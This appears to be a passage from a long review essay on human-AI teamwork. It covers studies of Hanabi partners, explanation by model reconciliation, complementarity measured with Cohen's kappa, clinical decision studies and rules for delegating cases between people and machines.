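The learned agents' scores are nearly identical in the first column but differ widely in the others. The rule-based agent, which its designer modelled on principles of human conversation, scored higher with people than with itself. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average score of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website. That figure is also uncertain, since *The Hanabi Challenge* notes that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach.

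Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment comparing Other-Play, a learned agent built specifically to work with unfamiliar partners, with SmartBot, a rule-based agent. Twenty-nine people played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly (p = .709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot and rated it better on nearly every question, including trust and teamwork. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that players found Other-Play unpredictable and unreliable, and disliked it even when the team scored well.

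In a larger experiment, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play with a selection of agents. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* reports that the team's final score only weakly predicted how much people liked an agent. Better predictors included how varied the agent's actions were, how well it worked with other AI agents, and how often it made plainly good moves or plainly bad ones, such as discarding a card already known to be playable.

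These predictors don't explain the 2021 result very well. In games among AI agents, Other-Play averaged 16.4 points with unfamiliar partners and SmartBot 10.4, yet people had preferred SmartBot. SmartBot also discarded known playable cards slightly more often, though it less often played cards known to be unplayable. It did, however, have a set of conventions that human players commonly use. The 241 people played with only eight agents, which is a small sample for learning what people like in a partner. Three of the eight were versions of one program, and one moved at random.

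Researchers are still working out how to measure this side of teamwork. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems. In one of its three studies, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.

Differences in skill cause a related problem. A chess engine may choose a move that wins only if the next five moves are perfect, which doesn't help if a weaker partner has to make some of them. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) tested this with team versions of chess. Engines built to allow for a weaker partner did better in these games than an engine modeled on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, but adapting to a partner made them weaker at ordinary chess. The partners were also chess engines, so it is unclear whether people would benefit as much.

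### Explaining an unexpected plan

When the machine's plan is better, changing it to suit the operator loses that advantage, but her expectations can be changed instead. In human-aware planning, a branch of AI that takes account of the people watching or sharing a task, a plan is *explicable* if the observer would expect it given what she knows. If she wouldn't, the planner can give her the facts that would make it sensible. Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Kambhampati and colleagues call this model reconciliation, because it brings the observer's model of the task closer to the planner's.

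Consider a program that chooses routes for an ambulance while a dispatcher watches. She has an old map.

| Route | Minutes on the dispatcher's map | Actual minutes | What she must learn before it looks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Street | 10 | 18 | Nothing |
| Ring road | 14 | 14 | Main Street has roadworks |
| Riverside | 16 | 11 | Main Street has roadworks, and Riverside has a new bridge |

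She needs both facts to see that Riverside is the best route. If she hears only about the bridge, Main Street still looks a minute faster, and if she hears only about the roadworks, the ring road looks best. The program's map may differ from hers in a hundred other streets, but the smallest sufficient explanation leaves those differences out because they don't affect the choice.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati's *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) lets the planner weigh the length of the explanation against the quality of the plan. Suppose explaining one fact counts as c extra minutes of driving. The totals are 18 for Main Street, 14 + c for the ring road and 11 + 2c for Riverside. If c is below 3, the program should take Riverside and explain both facts. Between 3 and 4, it should take the ring road and mention the roadworks. Above 4, it should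 take Main Street without explaining anything, although the drive is seven minutes longer than necessary. That last choice would be hard to defend with a patient on board, but it might be sensible for a parcel.

A less obvious problem with the ring road is that after hearing one true fact, the dispatcher thinks the ambulance is on the fastest route, when the program has found one that is three minutes faster. The method allows this because it requires only that the plan look best to her after the explanation. If she later finds out about the bridge, she will have reason to wonder what else the program left out.

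An explanation of this kind has an advantage over the target distances that MAHALO showed its controllers, since it gives the reason the machine didn't do what she expected. She can also check it by phoning someone about the roadworks, and if there are none, she has found an error in the program's map. But the program has to know what she believes. If she already knew about the roadworks and preferred Main Street because the ambulance could use its bus lane, the explanation wouldn't address her reason for preferring it.

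Model reconciliation works best when the two sides disagree about facts. In the right-angle conflict, the controller and the program agree about the facts but have different aims, so telling her that the program is saving miles would explain its choice without giving her a reason to prefer it.

Sometimes a person working with an AI agent has no time to take in its reasons. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) adds arrows to the Overcooked kitchen to show where the agent will probably go next. A player can use the arrows to keep out of the agent's way, even though they don't explain why it is going there.

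### Learning from the machine

People adjust to machines even when no one plans for it. In one Overcooked kitchen, the self-play agent always carried its soup to the counter by the same path, even when someone was in the way, and Carroll and colleagues saw players learn to step aside. They suspect this kind of adaptation is why self-play agents did less badly with real people than with the simulated person, which never learned. Siu and colleagues' participants also scored higher in their second set of Hanabi games. In these cases the person is the one who adapts, and she may learn only how to put up with the machine's habits.

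A more ambitious goal is for people to learn an AI system's strategy because it is better than their own. Schut and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They searched the internal activity of the chess program AlphaZero for patterns that distinguished the sequences of moves it chose from inferior ones. They kept the patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

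That is encouraging, particularly because the grandmasters saw only the moves, with no explanation in words. But the study had only four grandmasters and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier positions. The study also counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. This is reasonable in chess, where both sides want to win and AlphaZero is much better at it, but the right-angle conflict has no such agreed standard. Schut and colleagues did not test whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas months later or won more games with them.

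The nearest evidence from air traffic control comes from a study of the SSD display. *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices in Conflict Detection* (Borst, Visser and colleagues, 2016) examined whether students who trained with the SSD would understand traffic better once it was gone. Sixteen aerospace students learned a standard solution for each of five kinds of conflict, such as turning the slower aircraft behind the faster one. Half of them also had the SSD, which shows that this turn works because the slower aircraft has more safe headings on that side. The training took about three hours over two days and ended with a test on an ordinary radar screen.

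After excluding one outlier from each group, the researchers found no significant overall difference in performance. The most promising result came from a perpendicular conflict in which a third aircraft made the standard solution unsafe. Three of the seven students trained without the SSD chose the wrong aircraft to turn, compared with one of the seven trained with it. That would fit a deeper understanding among the students trained with the SSD, but a difference of two students could easily be chance, and they showed no such advantage in a head-on conflict that also required departing from the standard solution.

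The students who had used the SSD had learned an efficient strategy that depended on the display's precision. They steered an aircraft just outside the forbidden zone and turned it back towards its destination at the earliest safe moment. They tried to do the same on the radar screen, where they could no longer see the zone, but tended to turn back too early and then had to give further instructions to avoid the conflict they had just solved. The students who had never used the SSD waited longer before turning back and needed fewer corrections.

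Borst and colleagues also saw these students reflect more on their solutions and act less decisively. They suggest that this may be a healthy stage of learning that the students could not complete in two days. It could also be a drawback in a job that requires quick decisions. Only a longer study with trainee controllers could show which is true. It would need to test the trainees on the ordinary screen some months later, because they would have to use that screen if the new display failed.

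## When different mistakes make a better team

If a controller and a program make mistakes on different cases, each can correct the other, and together they may do better than either alone. Researchers call this complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it by comparing errors on the same set of cases:

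team's error < the smaller of the human's error and the AI's error

This standard is demanding because the team has to beat whichever of the two is better. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time, a program 85%, and the doctor using the program 80%. The program has helped the doctor, but the program alone would have made fewer mistakes.

### How often two solvers fail together

Two accuracy figures can't show whether complementarity is possible, because they don't show whether the mistakes fall on the same cases. Cohen's kappa measures this. Researchers mark each solver right or wrong on every case and count how often the two marks agree:

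κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two solvers with these accuracies would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. Kappa is zero in that case, 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases, and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. Kappa here measures error consistency, so two solvers who give different wrong answers on the same case still count as agreeing.

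*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides the numbers for a worked example. The researchers assembled 3,957 questions like those people face when they check AI systems, such as whether a chatbot's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. They recruited 416 people online. For each question, three people answered without help, three others answered with one kind of AI help, and another three answered with a second kind. Each group of three was treated as a committee, and its most common answer counted as the committee's answer. Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%.

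| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **Committee wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The observed agreement is 49.8% + 22.0% = 71.8%. The expected agreement is 0.625 × 0.653 + 0.375 × 0.347, or 53.8%. Kappa is therefore (0.718 − 0.538) / (1 − 0.538) = 0.39.

A perfect chooser, who picks the right answer whenever either side has it, would be right on 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0% of questions. In the next table, the two accuracies stay fixed and only the overlap between the mistakes changes.

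| How the mistakes fall | Both wrong | Perfect chooser | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same question | 0% | 100% | −0.56 |
| Independently | 13.0% | 87.0% | 0 |
| As Shi and colleagues observed | 22.0% | 78.0% | 0.39 |
| On the same questions as far as possible | 34.7% | 65.3% | 0.94 |

In the last row the committee never corrects Sonnet, so a perfect chooser gains nothing.

Shi and colleagues chose tasks with reliable reference answers on which both people and AI make mistakes, so the 12.7% doesn't estimate how often people can correct AI in general. They dropped several otherwise suitable tests because models already scored around 96%. A single person would also usually contribute less than a committee. On questions about cultural knowledge, individuals were right 60.2% of the time and committees of three were right 71.0% of the time.

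The researchers also compared people with a second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on the 3,163 questions set aside for testing. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, against 0.60 for the two models. (When accuracies are this close, the correlation nearly equals kappa.) Always choosing the better of Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would give 74.9% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for Sonnet and the committees. Although the committees were slightly less accurate than Gemini, they could correct more of Sonnet's mistakes, which is a reason to be cautious about having similar models check each other.

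### Knowing whom to believe

A perfect chooser would have to know the answers already. A real one has to decide whom to believe without knowing them, and the gain depends on how well it does so. In the example, exactly one side was right on 28.2% of questions. If a chooser picks the right side on a share q of these, and keeps the answers that both sides got right, then:

team accuracy = 49.8% + q × 28.2%

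| How often the chooser picks the right side | Team accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50%, by tossing a coin | 63.9% |
| 55%, by always choosing Sonnet | 65.3% |
| 70% | 69.5% |
| 100% | 78.0% |

To do better than always trusting Sonnet, the chooser needs some sign of who is right on the particular question. Tossing a coin does worse, and a chooser who knows only which side is more accurate overall would pick Sonnet every time.

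Such signs exist, but they are often weak. On the shorter household-robot tasks, the human committees correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, but they also refused 15 safe ones that it accepted. Someone who knew only that the two had disagreed in this way should side with the committees, but would be wrong about those 15. Some of this difference may come from caution rather than insight, because anyone who refuses more tasks will refuse more of both kinds.

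On the cultural questions, there was a clearer sign of which side was right. When Sonnet marked several of the proposed answers as true, people were right in 96 of the 119 cases where only one side was right. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 of 153 such cases. But most of these questions had exactly one true answer, and the researchers found the pattern after they knew the answers, so it might not help on another test.

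Confidence is the most obvious sign of which side to trust. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, Sonnet had stated more confidence in the correct one about 73% of the time and Gemini 68%, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement among the three people was higher for the correct answer 64% of the time. Automatic rules that chose either the people's or the AI's answer to each question, many of them based on such scores, averaged 0.3 points below the better side alone.

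### What happens when people see the AI's answers

A team can also let a person answer with the AI's help, rather than choose between two finished answers. Shi and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with short reasons but no indication of its top choice. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, which the person could edit.

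| | Candidates from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| Committees without and with help | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Committees where the model alone was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change where the model alone was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Committees given Sonnet's candidates did worse than Sonnet alone, so they captured none of the possible gain. Those given Gemini's help beat Gemini alone by about one point out of a possible 13.2. The possible gain also shrank once committees had seen Sonnet's candidates. They were then right where Sonnet was wrong on only about 7% of all questions, down from 12.7%, so even a perfect chooser could have gained less.

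One question shows how this can happen. A user had asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and raters had to say which of two nearly identical replies the user preferred. One reply ended by asking about a film the user had watched. All three unaided raters chose it, which matched the user's choice. Sonnet's note called the question about the film out of place, and all three raters who saw the note chose the other reply. (The raters could not see the earlier conversation, which may have explained the film, so the note was reasonable given what it was based on.)

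These comparisons don't prove that the help caused the losses, because the researchers could not show that they had assigned people to conditions at random. The assistants also had no web search, while the models answering alone had it on two sets of questions. On the factual set, one of those two, committees with Sonnet's candidates scored 26.3 points lower than unaided committees. Some of the loss may come from poor advice that the model would not have given with search.

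### What two formal papers assume and show

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, consider yes-or-no questions. A person judges the case, the AI gives its answer, and someone (or a program) combines the two into a final decision. The paper assumes nothing about how they do so. Its simplest theorem adds one condition, that the final decision never overturns an answer both sides gave. The team then beats both the person and the AI exactly when two things are true:

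- When the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than not.
- When it sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than not.

The proof works by counting the cases where the team's decision differs from the AI's answer. Each one either fixes an AI mistake or introduces a new one, so the team beats the AI if it fixes more mistakes than it introduces. The same reasoning applies when the decision differs from the person's answer. A more general theorem also counts cases where the decision overturned an answer that the person and the AI had both given.

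The result follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any yes-or-no task, however closely the errors are related. But researchers can't use it to predict whether a new team will succeed, because they can check the two conditions only once they know the right answers.

Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven sets of medical data in which clinicians had recorded a diagnosis before and after seeing an AI's answer. In three of them, the clinicians and AI together did better than either did alone. The table compares a failure, in which clinicians used short endoscopy videos to judge the risk of bleeding, with a success, in which they diagnosed growths in the bowel.

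| | Bleeding | Bowel growths |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right, AI wrong, clinician keeps answer | 410 | 954 |
| Clinician right, AI wrong, clinician switches | 75 | 540 |
| Clinician wrong, AI right, clinician keeps answer | 649 | 251 |
| Clinician wrong, AI right, clinician switches | 376 | 827 |
| Clinician's accuracy alone | 73% | 77% |
| AI's accuracy alone | 83% | 73% |
| Accuracy of final decision | 78% | 80% |

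In the bleeding study, clinicians who kept their answer when the AI disagreed were right 410 times and wrong 649 times, so the first condition was not met. In the bowel study, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times.

In all four failures the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who would have done better if they had deferred to it more often. Counts from Campagner and colleagues show that, across the four, clinicians kept 86% of their correct answers when the AI disagreed, but also kept 66% of their wrong answers when the AI had the right one. These results point to a different problem from the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong AI can erode people's willingness to correct it. A stronger AI also makes it harder for a team to count as complementary, because the team has to beat a higher score.

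The evidence has other limits. The AI was simulated in five of the seven datasets, and the largest gain, about nine points, came from a study with only 12 X-ray images.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, examine how much a team can gain from confidence. Their assumptions are much stronger:

- The question has two possible answers.
- Each side receives a signal with random noise that follows a bell curve, equally wide whichever answer is true.
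- Each side's confidence depends only on its signal.
- A fixed rule combines the two answers and confidence scores, with no discussion.

Under these assumptions, they claim that a rule of this kind can help a team beat its better member only if the correlation between the two sides' errors is below a threshold. For two equally accurate sides that do little better than chance, the threshold is roughly equal to their accuracy.

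The threshold is hard to rely on. The paper applies it to people and machines that are right 75% or 80% of the time, although a footnote says the formula is exact only near chance. Entering 80% for both sides in the full formula gives a threshold of 3.2, which is meaningless because a correlation can't exceed 1. The paper also says nearly perfect partners need almost unrelated errors, but its threshold rises with accuracy, which implies the opposite.

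A more basic reason to doubt the impossibility claim is that a rule that uses both confidence scores can work back to the two signals and average them. If the signals are equally informative, jointly follow a bell curve, and have noise with correlation r, averaging multiplies the variance of the noise by (1 + r)/2. Averaging therefore helps at least a little unless the noise is identical. If each side is right 80% of the time, the average would be right 88.3% of the time with uncorrelated noise, 83.4% with a correlation of 0.5, and 80.6% with a correlation of 0.9.

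Shared errors can therefore make the gain negligible without making it impossible. The paper's data fit this weaker claim. Across 4,000 pairs of people and image-recognition models, the average gain was 4.2 points when the error correlation was below the threshold. Above the threshold, it was 0.3 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Gains were also larger when the two members of a pair differed more in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

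### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, teams did worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone. The difference was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) in Hedges' g, which divides differences in performance by the spread of scores so that different tasks can be compared. Teams gained where people were better than the AI and lost where the AI was better. This pattern would fit people giving their own judgement too much weight, as the clinicians in the bleeding study did.

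The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents search for new experiments, read them and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers about generative AI, which barely overlap with the earlier set. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but again worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is lower than in the earlier study, but the two intervals overlap and the experiments differ, so it does not show that teams have got worse.

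Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not complementarity, where the team outperforms both the person and the AI alone. Comparing the team with whichever of the two scored higher may also be slightly unfair to the team, because both scores include random error and the higher one tends to be too high.

Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team. Teams in which the human and the AI handled different parts of the task did better than other teams, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the human and the AI working alone. Teams also gained more over people alone when the AI explained itself. These patterns are exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways. The automated reading adds uncertainty too, because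 the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage and otherwise relied on a second AI system to check the first.

In medicine, how answers are combined seems to matter a great deal. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources, but the doctors who could use it gained little of that advantage.

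Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined answers without asking doctors to judge the AI's advice. They took 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had already given for 2,133 written cases, and had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnose the same cases. Each doctor or model could list several diagnoses in order. The combination worked as follows:

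1. Software matched different names for the same condition, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" would count as one diagnosis.
2. Each diagnosis earned a full point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on.
3. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight for the source, based on how accurate doctors or that model had been on a separate set of cases.
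4. The diagnosis with the most points came first on the group's list.

Suppose a doctor with weight 1 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a model with weight 1.5 lists the clot first and heart failure second. Pneumonia gets 1 point, the clot gets 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and heart failure gets 0.75, so the group's first choice is the clot.

Groups that mixed doctors and models did better than groups of either alone. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and a single doctor named it in 30% to 38% of those. When a doctor missed the diagnosis, the models named it 31% to 51% of the time. Adding the best model to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor.

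Part of the reason may be that a diagnosis has many possible wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so agreement can be misleading. With hundreds of possible conditions, unrelated mistakes will usually differ, so a diagnosis that appears on several lists is more likely to be right. The scoring uses that agreement, so nobody has to decide whom to believe. It would fail if the models tended to make the same wrong diagnosis.

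The study used software to combine doctors' and models' answers, so it doesn't show how well a doctor and a model would work together on a ward. The models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones probably miss fewer of these cases, which would leave doctors less to add, unless the cases they still miss are easy for doctors.

### Is beating both the right goal?

Ferrario and colleagues raise four objections to using complementarity on its own as a standard. It has little theory to explain how a person and an AI should reconcile their answers. Researchers can confirm it only after they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whose answer to trust about today's patient. It measures only relative accuracy, and it ignores both the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it.

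To illustrate the objection about relative accuracy, suppose a person is right 40% of the time, an AI 45% and their team 50%. The team is complementary because it is more accurate than either member alone. If another AI is right 95% of the time and its team 94%, that team is not complementary, but any patient would prefer it. An overall gain can also hide a loss for one group of patients. As for time, Shi and colleagues found that people who took much longer with AI help were not consistently more accurate.

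Ferrario and colleagues nonetheless want to keep the concept. They draw on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, a team's record of outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone is one piece of evidence that its way of working is reliable. Other evidence includes whether the results hold up after software updates and whether the people involved have the right training. They also propose aiming for "efficient complementarity", which means weighing the gain in accuracy against the time and effort it takes.

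This is a good answer to the complaint that complementarity is known only in hindsight. A patient can't check a diagnosis when she receives it, but the team's record on similar cases gives her some reason to accept it. The answer is weaker when the AI changes often, because part of the record then comes from versions no longer in use. A good overall record also doesn't show the doctor whether to trust the AI or their own judgment when the two disagree. And if the AI alone has a better record than the team, the patient has a reason to prefer the AI's answer.

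### Different strategies, same mistakes

A person and a machine can use very different strategies and still make the same mistake. In the right-angle conflict, a controller might turn A behind B while a program turns both aircraft slightly. If the controller and the program rely on the same faulty radar position for B, either solution can bring the aircraft too close together. Mistakes can also differ when the strategy is the same, as with the dosing program that follows the doctor's rule but has an older reading.

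Some cases are also hard for everyone. Suppose a person and an AI each get 95% of the easy half of a set of questions right and 35% of the hard half, and that their mistakes within each half are unrelated. Each is then right 65% of the time overall, both are wrong on 21% of questions, and kappa is 0.40. These figures almost match those for the committees and Sonnet, although the only link between the two sides' mistakes in this example is the difficulty of the questions.

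The real questions varied widely in difficulty. On the robot tasks in the test set, the committees were right 84.7% of the time and Sonnet 78.3%, while on the lie-detection questions both scored about 47%. A kappa of 0.39 is therefore weak evidence that people and Sonnet reason alike. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to compare the mistakes people and Sonnet make on questions of similar difficulty, or test which cues each uses.

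Differences in strategy do not always improve accuracy, either. When a controller and a program choose different turns that are both safe, neither has made a mistake for the other to correct. This gives designers some room to combine conformance and complementarity. A program could independently work out which turns are safe, then recommend the one the controller would probably choose. It would match her preferences without copying her judgement of what is safe, so it could still catch some of her mistakes. Neither MUFASA nor MAHALO tested this approach.

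## Deciding which cases to hand to the machine

People often choose badly between their own answer and a machine's, so a team may do better to decide in advance whether a person or the machine handles each case. Delegation means giving the machine responsibility for a case or a step. To delegate well, an operator needs to know where the machine fails and how often.

Suppose two programs each resolve 90% of air traffic conflicts correctly. The first fails on every conflict that involves a climbing aircraft, which is one conflict in ten, and on no others. The second fails on one in ten of every kind. A controller who gets 95% of every kind right can hand the first program everything except the climbing aircraft, and together they will get 99.5% right. She should hand nothing to the second program, because it is worse than she is at every kind of conflict.

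### Learning where a machine fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) gave the name "error boundary" to the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. They built a game to find out which boundaries people can learn. Online workers watched objects pass along an assembly line while a program called Marvin classified each one as defective or not. A worker could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that computed the right answer and earned nothing.

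With these payoffs, accepting is worthwhile only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time on objects of that kind (4p > 16(1 − p)). The researchers had decided at random what made an object defective, so workers could not judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

In one version, Marvin failed on small circles. One worker first learned to distrust Marvin's answers on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She came to distrust its answers on those too, made another mistake on a red one, and finally worked out that the colour didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds.

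Workers scored higher when one combination of features, such as "red and square", covered all of Marvin's failures than when it took two. Scores generally fell as the objects gained more features. When Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fit the failure pattern, and never on other objects, workers' choices still improved with practice. But when it failed on 85% of the objects that fit the pattern and 15% of the others, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half.

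The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Outside the boundary, Marvin was right 85% of the time, barely above the 80% needed to break even, so accepting its advice earned an average of 1 cent per object instead of 4. Workers therefore had little reason to learn the pattern. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of the 25 workers in each condition to filter out spam, which may have excluded some honest workers who never found the boundary.

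Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers sometimes choose a slightly less accurate system if people can more easily learn when it fails. They also warn that an update can make the team less accurate even if it improves the system. Suppose a new version of the first program handles climbing aircraft perfectly but fails on a different 5% of conflicts, which raises its accuracy from 90% to 95%. If the controller keeps taking the climbing aircraft and handing over the rest, the team's accuracy drops from 99.5% to 94.5%, which is worse than the program would do alone.

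Users would not have to discover a change in an AI system through accidents if someone told them about it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users short descriptions of how a system performs on particular groups of cases. These descriptions can only cover weaknesses that the developers have already found.

### How beliefs about a machine change

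Marvin did one job, but people now use the same chatbot for many. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how 240 people's beliefs about an assistant changed from task to task. Participants looked for grammatical errors, planned day trips and answered questions about pictures. Each task had ten items, and the order of the tasks varied. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. For each item, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of getting the next item right.

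Expectations carried over between tasks. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues call this a departure from rationality because the tasks were unrelated, but that seems too strict. The assistant was the same each time, and a system that makes mistakes in grammar may well make them elsewhere, so someone who knew nothing else about it could reasonably carry over some of their opinion. The carry-over does become a problem when a system's abilities are as uneven as they were here.

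Within each task, people changed their minds about half as fast as Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose someone starts out believing that the assistant is right 70% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen five answers. She then sees ten answers, of which three are right. Bayes' rule would bring her estimate down to 43%:

(0.7 × 5 + 3) / (5 + 10) = 0.43

If she moves only half as far, she ends at 57% and still expects the assistant to be right more often than wrong.

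The benchmark depends on how firmly each participant held her belief, which the researchers inferred from her own predictions of how one right or wrong answer would change it. So the finding is that participants changed their beliefs about half as much as their own predictions implied. Some of them may simply have overestimated how open-minded they were.

Participants let the assistant answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in themselves. Each belief mattered even with the other held constant. Comparing the two is sensible, but if beliefs change slowly, people will keep delegating to a poor assistant for some time after the evidence shows that it is poor.

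### Delegation in a live tournament

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) watched experienced quiz players make such decisions under pressure. Twenty-three players in nine teams competed over 24 games, choosing their AI teammates from a pool of 16. A moderator read out clues that went from hard to easy, and any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned 10 points, while a wrong interruption lost the team 5 points and shut the whole team out of the question.

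The AI teammates answered on their own initiative unless the team muted them, and a mute lasted for the rest of the game. The first clue of one question mentioned a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An AI teammate interrupted to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute that AI.

The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them active. The teams gained 79% of what someone who knew all the questions and answers in advance could have gained. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The early decisions were further off than the late ones, by almost ten questions out of 20 on average, and one strong team lost points by muting too readily.

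Late muting would fit the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues measured, but any team that waits for evidence before muting will look late compared with someone who knows the future. The estimates also leave out the bonus round that a correct answer wins, worth about 25 points at the teams' average accuracy. This could make muting look better or worse than it was, because a muted teammate can neither win the bonus round nor lose the chance to play it.

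Muting an AI teammate is a crude way to delegate, because a team that silences it for being bad at music also loses its answers on military history, where the AI teammates did well. Gor and colleagues recommend controls that let people delegate by topic or difficulty.

In the bonus rounds, teams made a first guess, saw two AI answers and then gave a final answer. Their first guesses were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, slightly better than always picking the better of the two AI answers (77.6%). This result is much better than that of Shi and colleagues' committees. The players were experts who could talk the answers over, and writers had designed the questions so that people and AI would struggle with different ones. Even here, the AI's stated confidence was of little use, as teams were right 52.3% of the time when they relied on it to revise an answer.

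### Letting a rule decide

Instead of asking the operator to judge each case, designers can train a program to do the allocating. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. For each case, let d be 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if it goes to the machine. The loss is then:

loss = (1 − d) × [machine wrong] + d × [person wrong]

Each bracket equals 1 if that party would get the case wrong and 0 otherwise. The aim is to minimize the average loss. Each case adds its own term, so the best rule is to send a case to the person whenever she is more likely than the machine to get it right.

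Here is an invented example with three equally common kinds of conflict.

| Conflict | Machine's chance of being right | Controller's chance of being right | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft level | 98% | 88% | Machine |
| One aircraft climbing | 95% | 80% | Machine |
| Traffic avoiding a storm | 60% | 78% | Controller |
| Average | 84.3% | 82.0% | 90.3% under the rule |

The controller should still get the storm cases, even though she is less accurate on average and finds these conflicts the hardest. The rule compares her with the machine on each case, not with herself on other cases. If her time is scarce, designers can add a penalty for each case she handles. A penalty of 0.2 mistakes per case would outweigh her 18-point advantage, and the machine would get the storms too. The rule can't help with cases where both the person and the machine would fail.

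The program has to estimate these percentages from records of how this controller handled similar cases. Even with about 60 storm conflicts, an accuracy estimate near 80% could be off by about 10 points either way. MAHALO, by comparison, recorded six solutions per controller for each conflict. The records also have to show which answers were wrong. A later test may show whether a diagnosis was wrong, but a conflict can have several sound solutions, and working controllers so rarely let aircraft get too close that the records would contain hardly any mistakes to learn from.

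The rule also assumes that people and the machine will keep performing as they did in the records. If an update raises the machine's accuracy on storms to 90%, the old rule will still send storms to the controller, who gets 78% right. People change too, sometimes quickly. In the trivia tournament, when two AI teammates disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. The first figure is worse than guessing would produce on average, so chance may have exaggerated the improvement. Even so, a rule trained on the first round would probably have underrated these teams by the last.

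Such changes become harder to notice once the rule is in use. If the controller gets only the conflicts involving storms, nobody collects new evidence on how well she handles climbing aircraft. Designers could occasionally send a case to the other party at random, but in air traffic control this would mean deliberately giving some conflicts to whoever seems more likely to get them wrong.

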